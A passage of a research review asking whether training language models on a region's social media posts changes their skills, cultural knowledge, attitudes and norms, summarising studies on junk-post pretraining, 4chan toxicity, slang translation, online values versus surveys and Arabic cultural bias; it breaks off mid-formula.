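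### Does training on posts damage a model?

Xing and colleagues tested whether training on social media posts causes something like "brain rot" in language models. "Brain rot" is a popular term for what too much trivial online content supposedly does to people. The team continued pretraining Meta's Llama 3 8B and three smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on posts. All four models had already learned to follow instructions.

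The study defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into junk and high quality by content, and its labels matched those of human annotators 76 per cent of the time. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens, and the models trained on it three times. The team then trained every model on 5,000 examples of following instructions, because training on raw text damages that skill.

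With the first definition, Llama's accuracy on hard school science questions, where it was meant to reason before answering, was 72.1 per cent after training on the control posts and 57.2 per cent after training on the junk. Its score on finding and combining information in long texts was 89.7 after the control posts and 71.0 after the junk. GPT-4o-mini classified the reasoning errors, and the most common was answering without any reasoning.

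These figures, which the paper puts in its abstract or bases its argument on, come from the most affected of the four models. On the same science questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 88.0 to 83.5 and the newest Qwen model's from 90.3 to 86.4. Junk data chosen by the second definition also did less harm than junk chosen by the first.

The first definition combines length and popularity, so the team also varied them separately. Short posts alone lowered Llama's score on the science questions by 10.0 points, and popular posts alone lowered it by 16.6. Short posts were worse for safety, raising the risk score for complying with harmful requests by 28.6 points, compared with 6.4 for popular posts. Much of the safety damage may therefore come from brevity, which is hard to remove from a collection of posts.

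The most useful results for the question of regional data are in the appendix, where the team compared Llama after training on a random sample of X posts with Llama after training on C4, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages. The number of tokens and the training procedure were the same. A company that collected a country's posts without much filtering would have data closer to the random sample than to the junk data.

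| Llama 3 8B, after further training on | Science questions, with reasoning | Long texts | Risk on harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No posts or web pages | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random X posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular X posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Long, ignored X posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |

Training on random posts and training on web pages each lowered the model's score on the science questions by about ten points, so the loss came from this kind of further training rather than from posts in particular. On long texts, random posts lowered the score by 14 points more than web pages did, and they also made the model riskier. A developer who compared the model only before and after training on posts would wrongly blame the posts for the loss on science questions.

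The damage looks less alarming for a large company. When 20 per cent of the posts were junk and the rest were control posts, Llama scored almost the same as with no junk (71.2 against 72.1 on the science questions, and 89.7 in both cases on long texts). A learning rate ten times lower, which makes each adjustment to the model smaller, also removed much of the harm. Meta plans to use the posts as one source among many.

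However, the harm was hard to undo. Even with ten times as many instruction examples, the junk-trained Llama still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science questions. Commercial post-training is far more extensive, so it might undo more of the harm.

The claims about personality need the most caution. On a test of "dark" traits, Llama's score for psychopathy was 2.2 before training, 39.7 after training on the control posts and 75.7 after training on the junk. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose only from 0.5 to 1.1 after the junk, and the newest Qwen model's score fell from 21.5 to 2.1. Llama's large increase therefore doesn't seem to be a general effect of training on posts from X.

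No independent team appears to have replicated the experiment. Xing and colleagues say their results should not be generalized to all social media. They used only English posts and removed any with characters outside the basic Latin set, so the study provides no evidence about regional languages.

### Toxic posts and easier correction

A second experiment used much more abusive text and reached a more positive conclusion. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on C4 plus posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan text in steps of 5 per cent, up to 25 per cent, with two training runs for each mix. The models had about a billion parameters and were trained on between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens.

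Training on 4chan text made the models more toxic. With 10 per cent 4chan text, the toxicity of a model's output on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on a scale of 100. But the same model was much easier to correct. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Weak steering lowered the score of the model trained without 4chan text to 36.3 and that of the 4chan model to 16.3. Preference training, a common post-training method that teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, lowered the scores to 38.9 and 27.5. After fine-tuning on good examples, the scores were close, at 39.3 and 37.6.

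The explanation Li and colleagues propose is geometric. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to lie close together. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(*i*) = max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Here *vᵢ* and *vⱼ* are vectors of length 1, so the value is 0 when concept *i* is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity overlaps heavily with some harmless concept, steering away from toxicity will disturb the harmless one too.

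In a toy model with 12 concepts and only 4 dimensions, the concepts had to overlap, by at least √[(12 − 4) / (11 × 4)], or about 0.43, on average. A concept that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell as the team added examples of it. After the language models were trained on 4chan, simple classifiers applied to their internal activity also recognised toxicity better, by about one percentage point on average.

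By analogy, a model that sees many posts in which people break local norms and get told off might form a clearer concept of what counts as rude locally. Nobody tested that here, but it would be consistent with a benefit for detecting offensive language.

When 4chan text made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, the steered model's toxicity rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Strong steering cut toxicity to 2.6 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. A standard attack for extracting harmful answers succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time against the steered 4chan model and 46 per cent against the steered clean one, but the test used only 200 prompts, so the difference could easily be chance.

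The experiment also provides little evidence about how 4chan text affects reasoning, because the models had almost no reasoning ability to begin with. Their MMLU scores rose from 31.2 per cent with no 4chan text to 32.8 per cent with 20 per cent 4chan text, but this offers little reassurance after the brain rot results. Random guessing would give 25 per cent on MMLU, and on the hard science questions all the models scored 25 or 26 per cent, which is also about chance.

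Later work supports part of the result and narrows it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that another team also found that harmful training data sometimes led to safer models. In its own experiments, though, removing text about biological threats from pretraining gave lasting protection against that knowledge. It hypothesises that filtering works for scientific knowledge but not for behaviour such as toxicity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models could learn to recognise and refuse questions about medicine after filtering had removed the subject, and that removing individual tokens made this easier. Neither paper repeats the 4chan experiment, but together they suggest that adding harmful data helps with toxicity at most, and that developers should not assume it helps with anything else in a country's posts.

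### Gains in informal language

Evidence that training on posts helps a model with informal language is limited. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) addresses writing such language, which is a separate skill from understanding it. It proposes fine-tuning models on German and English X posts and checking whether a classifier can still distinguish the models' posts from human ones. Its hypothesis is that fine-tuning makes the imitation better but still detectable.

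The best recent evidence on understanding comes from translation. *Retrieval-Enhanced Cultural Evaluation for Social Media Translation Training* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and Zhejiang University trained models to translate Chinese posts into English. One of their examples is the expression 硬控. In video games it means immobilising an opponent, but on social media people use it to say that something has captivated them. A translator who knows only the gaming sense will write "forcibly controlled", so a post about enjoying a cute cat video will seem to describe coercion.

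The team collected 3 million posts and comments, had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro translate them, and used a separate model to judge whether each translation preserved the meaning and tone. After one round of revision, they kept 2.4 million pairs of posts and translations for training. They then trained the models further on difficult posts, using the judge's scores as the reward.

Human evaluators rated translations of 980 posts, titles and comments collected at least five months after the last training post. The share of acceptable translations from the 9-billion-parameter model rose from 68.7 to 90.1 per cent after training on the pairs, and to 90.7 after the extra practice. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it rose from 77.5 to 90.3 and then 92.7. Most of the improvement in both models came from the pairs.

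The gains do not show that raw posts would have the same effect. The models were trained on posts paired with Gemini's translations and short notes on the difficult expressions, so the slang was already explained. In Meta's plan, as in most pretraining, the model would have to work out the meaning from context. There is also no comparison model trained on the same number of translated news sentences.

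Slang also goes out of date. Although the judge model had been trained on tens of thousands of human-rated translations, its judgements matched people's more often when it could search the web for unfamiliar expressions. Its accuracy in telling acceptable translations from unacceptable ones rose from 70.9 to 77.9 per cent.

The specialised models also got worse at translating ordinary text. On FLORES, a standard test of general translation, their output matched the reference translations less closely than the original models' output did. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this to a more conversational style, but they also found a few errors of meaning. In one sentence, a person who had assisted President Carter "in diplomatically handling world affairs" became someone who helped him "handle a lot of international stuff". The model had used the casual style of social media posts where it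 didn't fit, and had left out the mention of diplomacy.

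## Do a region's posts reflect the values of the people who live there?

Even a model that learned everything in a region's posts would pick up its residents' values only if the posts reflect them. Researchers can check this without training a model for deployment, by comparing the values people express online with survey answers from the same places. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about Meta's claim, because a model could still learn local facts from posts that match the surveys poorly, and it could fail to learn residents' values even when the posts reflect them.

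### Schwartz's ten values on Reddit

The most direct comparison uses the ten values in Schwartz's theory, which the PVQ-21 questionnaire also measures. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) looked for all ten in Reddit posts and comments.

They trained two classifiers on English sentences that people had already labelled with Schwartz's values. The first estimates the probability that a text is relevant to a given value. If that probability is above 0.5, the second estimates whether the text's stance towards the value is positive or negative. For example, "I never went to church" is relevant to tradition and has a negative stance towards it. A community's scores are averages over its posts and comments.

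The training sentences came largely from debates, so the team checked the classifiers on Reddit text too. Three of the researchers ranked sets of three posts by how strongly each expressed a value, and the team compared the rankings using Spearman's ρ. If *dᵢ* is the gap between the two ranks of item *i*, and there are *n* items, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *dᵢ*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If a survey and Reddit posts give the same ranking of five countries for tradition, except that first and second are swapped and so are fourth and fifth, the squared rank differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

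The three researchers agreed with each other at 0.63 on average, and the relevance classifier agreed with their combined ranking at 0.51. This was a fairly easy test, because each set contained one post that the classifier had rated clearly relevant, one borderline and one irrelevant. The stance classifier scored 0.72 on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Stance was hard for people to label too, and on self-direction the two researchers who labelled it initially agreed less often than chance would predict.

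Borenstein and colleagues then tried the method on the subreddits (Reddit communities) of the 50 US states. The relevance of tradition in a state's subreddit correlated with the state's conservatism in a survey (0.55) and with its religiosity (0.63). People in conservative states evidently talk about tradition more, but they don't necessarily speak well of it, since r/atheism was also among the subreddits where tradition came up most.

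To compare countries, the team looked for suitable subreddits for the 49 countries in the survey and found them for 41, leaving out subreddits used mainly by tourists or other non-residents. They kept only posts in the language that citizens were most likely to use online, and sampled up to 2,000 posts and 2,000 comments per country. After they dropped countries with fewer than 250 texts, 32 remained. They translated the texts into English with Google Translate and ran the classifiers, which produced a matrix with a row for each country and 10 columns. They then compared each column with the survey's ranking of the same countries.

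| Value | Rough meaning | ρ between Reddit and survey |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | 0.22 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 0.16 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 0.10 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | 0.04 |
| Universalism | Concern for all people and for nature | 0.01 |
| Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking norms | −0.04 |
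| Self-direction | Independent thought and choice | −0.12 |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | −0.16 |
| Power | Status and control | −0.21 |
| Benevolence | Care for people close to oneself | −0.31 |

The average is −0.03, which is effectively no relationship. Borenstein and colleagues conclude that nobody should use online behaviour directly as a proxy for offline values.

### Why the countries might not match

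Part of the problem is the small sample. With 32 countries, a coefficient has to be above about 0.35 or below about −0.35 to be distinguishable from zero, and none of the ten is that large. For tradition, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.53, and its upper end is almost as high as the correlation found among US states. The result rules out a close match between Reddit and the survey, but a moderate one is still possible for tradition.

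Classifier error is an obvious possible explanation, but random mistakes on single posts mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of them. The relevance classifier's results also showed a clear pattern among the US states. Errors that differ between languages do more damage because they don't cancel out. The team checked a sample of the translations and found them satisfactory, but a translation can read well and still lose the writer's attitude, as when Chinese slang meaning "captivated" is translated as "forcibly controlled".

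Measurement problems may have hidden a weak relationship. The researchers agreed most about stance on hedonism, stimulation and tradition. The average correlation is 0.14 for those three values and −0.10 for the other seven. With only ten values, this difference could easily be a coincidence.

More fundamentally, a values questionnaire measures how important something is to a person, while relevance measures how often it comes up. r/CombatFootage is one of the subreddits where security is discussed most, and people presumably discuss safety most when they lack it. People in a peaceful country could rank security very high and hardly ever mention it.

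Measuring stance doesn't solve this. Under the guidelines for the test labels, a text counted as negative if it described someone disregarding the value. A grandmother's angry post about a guest refusing her dish would therefore be labelled negative towards tradition, although she is defending it. This may be why r/monarchism unexpectedly came out with a negative stance towards tradition.

The survey is also an imperfect reference. It has the weaknesses of values questionnaires described earlier, and Borenstein and colleagues note that they use "countries" as shorthand for the various populations and regions it covered.

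### Tweets within one country and across many

*Building Knowledge-Guided Lexica to Model Cultural Variation* (Havaldar, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) reports moderate correlations between American tweets and survey data, although Borenstein and colleagues cite it as having found no correlation. The study used 1.5 billion geolocated tweets from 6 million US users to measure collectivism (an emphasis on the community) and individualism (an emphasis on each person's rights and concerns).

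They began with short lists of words from a cultural psychologist, such as "duties", "loyal" and "shame" for collectivism. A program added words with similar meanings, then removed any word whose use across counties didn't rise and fall with the rest of its list. A county's score was the weighted frequency of the remaining words. They combined the county scores into state scores and compared these with an older survey-based ranking of collectivism and with measures of religiosity, ingroup bias and how often grandparents and children share a home. The correlations averaged 0.41 for collectivist words and −0.53 for individualist words, which were expected to correlate negatively.

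The result depended heavily on the choice of words. The psychologist's own list of collectivist words, without the program's changes, had an average correlation of −0.20, which on its own would have suggested that tweets contradict the surveys. The program removed words including "community" and "benefit" (which can mean a fundraising gala). A null result like the one for Reddit could therefore reflect a poor measure, unrepresentative posts, or both.

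The positive result is probably a little inflated, because Havaldar and colleagues chose the settings that best matched the same four measures they used to validate the scores. Their survey data were also sparse. The latest wave of the World Values Survey averaged only 52 participants per state.

In a further test, researchers asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, to write tweets as residents of four states. Real tweets from New York and Massachusetts were more individualist than those from Louisiana and Mississippi. The model's tweets didn't reproduce this difference in values. They showed some cultural knowledge of the states, but mostly clichés such as pizza, crawfish and Mardi Gras.

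The obvious reason results are better within the United States is that the states share a language and the same few platforms. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) provides a newer comparison between countries. It uses an index built from about 10 billion geolocated tweets, with annual figures for 61 countries. The paper compares this index with the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey on mental well-being, physical health, and spirituality and religion.

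For each subject, the study estimated what several tweet-based indicators had in common, did the same for several survey questions, and correlated the two results. The indicators within each source fitted together well. The two sources matched better on some subjects than on others, perhaps because the tweets and survey questions on those subjects concerned more similar things. Posts may therefore reflect some aspects of a population much better than others. Only the religious part of the study is close to values. *Religious expression and well-being across countries and regions* (2026), which uses the same index, warns that a higher score can mean more frequent or more favourable religious posts and can't be read as a larger share of religious residents.

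### The same people online and in a survey

When a region's posts don't match its residents' values, the people who post may be unusual, or ordinary people may express themselves differently online. Comparing whole regions can't show which explanation is right. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by comparing 1,129 Americans' tweets with the same people's survey answers. The topics were Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines, so the study concerns opinions rather than general values.

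The researchers read each tweet and judged whether its author was for, against or neutral. They almost never confidently identified anyone as neutral, although the share of neutral people in the survey ranged from 8 per cent on Trump to 44 per cent on vaccines. Even with neutral answers left out, about 30 per cent of the people whose tweets seemed to favour vaccines or masks had given the opposite answer in the survey. When a tweet seemed to oppose vaccines or masks, its author's survey answer matched more than 90 per cent of the time.

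Some of these people had simply changed their minds, for example by getting vaccinated after the survey. But over the same length of time, a person's answers to two surveys agreed more often than a tweet and a survey answer did. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people tweet once they have made up their minds, and that the norms on Twitter, which leans left, may affect which opinions people are willing to express. The exact percentages don't describe Twitter as a whole, because the team chose similar numbers of people from each camp. Still, a model that learned opinions from such posts would probably underestimate how many people are undecided.

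### How posts and population come apart

Many people with social media accounts never post. Joseph and colleagues collected 15,160 valid Twitter handles from survey respondents, and only 52 per cent of those accounts had ever sent a tweet. Even fewer people attach a location to their posts, and Iacus and colleagues note that the age, education and income of this group may vary between countries. When countries are ranked by their values, this variation matters more than a skew that is the same everywhere. If Reddit users in every country were less traditional than their compatriots by the same amount, Reddit posts would still rank the countries correctly.

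Among people who post, a few write most of the text. According to University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), 10 per cent of users produce over 90 per cent of political content online. Suppose 10 per cent of users also wrote 90 per cent of posts about manners, and that 20 per cent of these heavy posters and 60 per cent of everyone else thought a guest must eat the first dish. Then 56 per cent of users would support the rule (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 60), but only 24 per cent of posts would come from people who support it (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60). A developer could reduce this distortion by limiting the number of posts per author, but the data would still leave out people who never post.

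Some residents keep quiet because they expect disagreement. For *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) surveyed members of twelve political subreddits and received 439 responses. Participants who thought they were in the minority on a topic stayed silent 72.1 per cent of the time, and were half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. On r/politics, 74.4 per cent of the content was liberal, while 58.6 per cent of active members were. That comparison is rough, because the team judged content by the political leaning of the news sites that posts linked to.

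Moderation could widen the gap between what people post and what they value. Moderators remove some content, and Zhao and colleagues found that participants were less likely to share minority opinions in communities with stricter moderation, and more likely to share them in communities they saw as diverse. Both findings are correlations, so moderation may not be the cause. Communities also have informal rules. *Social Data*, a review of the problems with such data, gives the example of commenters on news sites who copy the length and coverage of other people's comments.

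Ranking by engagement determines which posts people see, so a company that trained on every public post would not inherit the ranking directly. But people learn what gets attention, and *Perception and misperception of social corrections* describes how platforms disproportionately reward surprising, extreme or divisive content. A developer can also accidentally reintroduce the ranking by treating popularity as a sign of quality. In their main collection, Borenstein and colleagues dropped every post and comment with fewer than ten upvotes to reduce noise. That may well remove spam, but it also removes opinions the community dislikes or ignores.

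Finally, some of the people posting may not live in the region. The Reddit comparison includes China among its 32 countries, but the Chinese authorities block Reddit, so many of the people writing in China's subreddits presumably live abroad. Geolocation also makes errors. A tourist's tweet from Rome counts as Italian, and an emigrant in Berlin who writes to her family in Turkish every day counts as German.

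### Likes and clicks track culture better

The best evidence that platform data reflect cultural differences comes from Facebook, which assigns interests to its users for advertising. Obradovich, Özak and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding the measurement of culture with a sample of two billion humans*, recorded what share of each country's users had each of nearly 60,000 interests, then used these shares to calculate how far apart every pair of countries was. Across 69 countries, these distances had a correlation of 0.54 with distances based on the World Values Survey.

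The Facebook data also showed divisions within countries and across borders. German regions split roughly along the old East-West border. Almost every European region was closest to another region in its own country. The two exceptions, Flanders and County Donegal, both lie along borders that changed in the past two centuries.

A correlation between distances means that countries far apart in one source tend to be far apart in the other, but it doesn't show which country is more traditional. Obradovich and colleagues partly addressed this by training an algorithm on the interests to predict almost 50 specific traits, including generosity and gender bias. Its predictions correlated with the measured traits at 0.6 on average.

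This is much better than the Reddit result, but the data are interests that Facebook infers from likes, clicks, downloads, location and behaviour on other websites, rather than posts. They therefore cover people who read and never write, and don't depend on what someone is willing to say in public. Obradovich and colleagues acknowledge that time spent on religious websites doesn't reveal how important religion is to a person. Their study is good evidence that Facebook holds information about cultural differences, but much weaker evidence that a model could learn those differences from the text of posts.

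### What praise and blame can reveal

Posts may reflect a region's norms better than its values. A survey can only ask about norms its designers thought of, and the World Values Survey has no question about the grandmother's dish. A thread in which forty people scold the guest could reveal a rule that no researcher knew to ask about. Public reactions are also one way people enforce norms.

Online reactions to someone refusing the dish may reflect the platform's norms more than the norms people follow at dinner. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel argue in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (2024), whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*, that norms on social media tend to be more extreme than offline ones and mislead people about what others think. The incidents discussed online are often more extreme too. *Morality in the anthropocene*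 reports that immoral acts people learn about online tend to provoke more outrage than those they witness in person. A model that correctly learns from such threads that refusing the dish is rude could still overestimate the offense and conclude that it ends friendships.

A lack of criticism is even harder to interpret. *Perception and misperception of social corrections* asked people in the UK and the Arab Gulf states about challenging others online for violating norms of gender equality and social inclusion. People in both places misjudged how others felt about such challenges, but in different ways. The paper also examined barriers to speaking up, including damage to relationships and a sense of futility. If these barriers keep people quiet, a thread without criticism doesn't show that readers approved, and silence may mean different things in different regions.

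People who complain online about a rule or custom may still support it. Joseph and colleagues found many tweets from parents worn out by homeschooling during lockdown, and many of these parents still supported the lockdowns. Similarly, a son-in-law who complains online about having to eat a dish his in-laws serve may expect his own guests to eat it.

Comments are therefore probably better evidence that a norm exists than of how many people hold it or how much they care about it. Researchers could test this by collecting apparent norms from a region's threads, turning them into short scenes like those in NormAd, and asking a representative sample of residents to judge them. If residents recognised most of the rules but judged violations less harshly than the commenters did, the threads would be useful for identifying norms but would overstate how strongly residents hold them.

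## Does training on local posts change a model's knowledge, attitudes or norms?

Nobody appears to have published an ablation that adds a region's posts to the training of a current model, which would answer the question most directly. The teams behind several recent models have instead tested other kinds of regional text. *Marco-MoE* (2026), which presents a family of multilingual models, describes adding computer-generated text about particular cultures and regions late in pretraining. In runs of 10 billion tokens, this consistently raised scores on three tests of local knowledge, including one Indonesian and one Turkish test. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) compares 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of educational and computer-generated Portuguese text.

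At least some languages have enough data for this kind of training. *Testimole-Conversational* (2026) presents 30 billion words from Italian discussion boards, written between 1996 and 2024, and suggests that pretraining on them could improve a model's knowledge of niche subjects. Meta makes much the same claim.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments published between 2022 and 2025 on models that are tiny by today's standards. Many of these models only classify text or fill in missing words, and can't hold a conversation. The results can show what a model can learn from posts, but the size of any effect may be very different in a current chatbot.

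### Knowledge: Arab and Western names

Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, tested whether models fill a gap in an Arabic sentence with something Arab or something Western. The title refers to models that suggested an alcoholic drink even though the sentence mentioned Islamic prayer. The team's test, CAMeL, has 20,368 Arab and Western entries, covering people's names, dishes, drinks, clothes, cities, authors, places of worship and football clubs. It also has 628 sentences adapted from Twitter/X posts, each with a gap where the original name stood. In 250 of them the context is Arab, so only an Arab entry fits. The other 378 are neutral.

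The Cultural Bias Score (CBS) compares every Arab entry with every Western entry. For a sentence *t*, with *N* Arab entries *a* and *M* Western entries *b*, it is

CBS = (1 / *NM*) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[*P*(*bⱼ* | *t*) > *P*(*aᵢ* | *t*)]

The bracket is 1 if the model gives the Western entry a higher probability than the Arab one, and 0 otherwise, so the score is the percentage of pairs in which the Western entry gets the higher probability.

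Suppose a cook writes that today she made an Arab dish called ___. In this invented example, a model gives kabsa a probability of 4 per cent, maqluba 2 per cent, molokhia 0.5 per cent, lasagne 3 per cent and pancakes 1 per cent. Lasagne is more probable than maqluba and molokhia, and pancakes are more probable than molokhia, so the Western dish is more probable in three of the six pairs and the score is 50 per cent. The score doesn't depend on the size of the differences, so it would still be 50 per cent if the probability of kabsa rose to 40 per cent and the order stayed the same.

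On the sentences with an Arab context, a perfect model would score close to 0 and one choosing at random about 50. The models in the study scored between 45.5 and 63.5. AraBERT, which was trained only on Arabic text, scored 49.3 on these sentences and 50.9 on the neutral ones, so the Arab context hardly affected its choices.

The bias also appeared in other tasks. When Naous and colleagues asked the models for stories, the models used the word "poor" more often for characters with Arab names than for those with Western names. Most models also recognised Western names and places in text better than Arab ones, with a gap of up to 20 F1 points for places.

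### Are tweets the remedy?

To see whether the bias came from the training text, Naous and colleagues trained a 4-gram model on each of six Arabic corpora. A 4-gram model only counts how often each word follows the three words before it, so any bias it has comes directly from the text. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the strongest Western bias, followed by those trained on international news and on a web crawl. The models trained on two collections of local news and on 60 million tweets had the weakest. The team suggests that developers consider local news and tweets as training data for models better adapted to Arab culture.

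This result supports training on local text in general more than on posts specifically. International and local news are the same kind of writing, so the difference between them probably comes from the places and people they cover. Tweets and local news ranked together at the bottom, so developers have no clear reason to prefer tweets.

The test may also have favoured the tweets, because its sentences came from Twitter/X and about 69 per cent of those with an Arab context were in dialect. The phrase just before the gap is more likely to occur in other tweets than in an encyclopaedia. In addition, a 4-gram model of this kind assigns zero probability to any sequence it has never seen. If neither entry in a pair has ever followed the phrase, the two tie, and the formula counts a tie as 0. Unless the team handled ties differently, a corpus could therefore get a low score partly because it contains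 too little relevant text.

The appendix has better evidence because it gives scores for neural models trained on tweets. AraBERT-T is AraBERT after further training on the same 60 million tweets. Comparing the two directly tests the effect of posts from a region, although there is no control model with the same amount of further training on other text. After training on the tweets, the smaller version's average score rose from 49.3 to 50.3, while the larger version's fell from 48.2 to 46.5. The category scores show a pattern that is not visible in these averages.

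| Category | Smaller model, before and after tweets | Larger model, before and after tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 39.2 → 36.7 | 38.6 → 33.9 |
| Drinks | 46.4 → 41.3 | 48.0 → 41.3 |
| Men's clothing | 69.1 → 62.6 | 65.1 → 57.4 |
| Women's clothing | 63.8 → 59.9 | 59.0 → 56.6 |
| Places of worship | 65.9 → 58.4 | 62.7 → 61.8 |
| Men's names | 42.3 → 49.9 | 39.7 → 34.6 |
| Women's names | 42.0 → 50.6 | 37.8 → 39.6 |
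| Cities | 41.3 → 47.7 | 44.3 → 47.2 |
| Authors | 42.6 → 48.4 | 40.7 → 44.4 |
| Football clubs | 41.9 → 47.2 | 46.4 → 48.3 |

After training on tweets, both models more often chose Arab food, drinks, clothes and places of worship, but also Western cities, authors, football clubs and women's names. Each of these categories moved in the same direction on the neutral sentences. Scores varied by up to five points between runs, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the overall pattern probably isn't.

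One plausible explanation is that people tweet about their own food and clothes, but also about Real Madrid and foreign celebrities. Their posts would then teach a model about both everyday life in the region and its residents' interest in the rest of the world. Reflecting that interest counts against the model on this test, although it might be an accurate picture of Arab users.

A comparison of two other models, both built by another team, is less favourable to tweets. ARBERT was trained on formal Arabic and MARBERT only on a billion tweets. ARBERT scored 46.4 and MARBERT 49.3, so ARBERT was the less Western of the two, even though the test sentences came from Twitter/X. A model trained only on Arabic posts can therefore still choose a Western name about half the time, but the two corpora differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that tweets do harm.

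Grammatical style affected which culture's entries these models chose. Arabic speakers often leave out the pronoun "I" because the verb already shows who is speaking. When Naous and colleagues removed it from the neutral sentences, nearly all the multilingual models chose Western entries less often. The team suspects that some Arabic training text is translated from English and therefore combines English-like grammar with Western subjects. Posts could help here simply because people write them in natural Arabic.

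None of this measures norms. A model may put "coffee" in the sentence about prayer because it often follows those words, without having learned that offering a guest wine would cause offence. Extra knowledge also doesn't necessarily bring a model's values closer to a population's. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) trained models on generated conversations in which characters from a culture interact socially. It also tested training on conversations that only shared facts about the culture, which made no difference to how well the models' values matched the population's. Both kinds of conversation were synthetic, so the result is only indirect evidence about training on local posts.

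### Attitudes: copying the opinions in partisan tweets

Experiments on American politics give some of the clearest signs that training on posts can change the opinions a model expresses. They compare political groups rather than regions, so they too are only indirect evidence about regional data. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 4.76 million tweets by Democrats and another copy on the same number by Republicans. They classed users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones.

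The researchers had each copy complete phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" a thousand times, and a separate program rated the completions as positive, neutral or negative. They did this for 30 public figures and social groups and noted which copy's completions were more positive about each. They compared the results with an April 2020 survey by the American National Election Studies (ANES), in which 3,080 adults rated the same figures and groups from 0 to 100.

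The two copies correctly identified the warmer party 97.3 per cent of the time, or for about 29 of the 30 items. Always answering "Democrats" would have given 21 correct answers. Searching for tweets that contained the person's surname or the group's name, then rating their sentiment in the same way, gave 28. GPT-3, a larger model not trained on these tweets, also got 28 right when its prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think", but 25 with three other wordings of the rest of the prompt. Training on the tweets therefore gave about one more correct answer than the best alternatives.

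The models also copied heavily from the training tweets, which already contained 65 per cent of the checked completions from the Republican model and 70 per cent of those from the Democratic model. Jiang and colleagues trained each model for ten passes over its tweets, and they recommend fewer passes to reduce repetition. A model can pass this test by repeating its training tweets, without having an attitude that it would apply to a new question. The result is still good evidence that the tweets contained the parties' opinions, because a GPT-2 trained from scratch on tweets alone was right for about 27 items.

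*Polling Latent Opinions* (Feldman, Foulds and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a model can go beyond its training text. It reports that GPT-2 models trained on Yelp restaurant reviews could write reviews with the right sentiment about "vegetarian options" even when that phrase was missing from the training reviews. Copying whole reviews can't explain this, but generalising slightly from other text about menus could.

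### Why a region is harder than a party

The two parties differ most over the politicians in the survey, and Jiang and colleagues excluded Twitter users who followed politicians from both parties. By contrast, a developer who collects a country's posts gets a mix of committed, undecided and uninterested people. Twitter users also mention Joe Biden very often, while very few posts mention norms such as whether a guest may refuse a grandmother's dish.

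The test was also easier, because the model only had to identify which of two groups was warmer towards someone. A model can do that and still badly misjudge how warm either group is. Both copies of the model were quite positive about the Democratic candidate Andrew Yang, which *CommunityLM* attributes to Twitter's unusual user base. An error like that matters much more when a model is meant to match a whole population than when a test compares two groups of Twitter users.

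He, Rao and colleagues (2024) studied groups with mixed politics in *Reading Between the Tweets*. They sorted 135,000 Twitter users into communities by the news outlets they shared, trained a separate GPT-2 on the tweets of each of the 20 largest communities, and measured two rank correlations.

The first correlation measured how well the models ranked the communities by warmth towards a given person or group. It reached about 0.45, and 0.50 when each model also trained on tweets from the communities that its own community retweeted. The second measured how well each model ranked the people and groups its own community liked most and least, and the best result was 0.16.

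The higher correlation is also the less informative one. ANES had not surveyed these communities, so the team estimated each one's true rating. If *r* is the share of a community's tweets that are liberal, and *L* and *C* are the average ratings by liberals and conservatives in the survey, the estimate is

*s* = *rL* + (1 − *r*)*C* = *C* + *r*(*L* − *C*)

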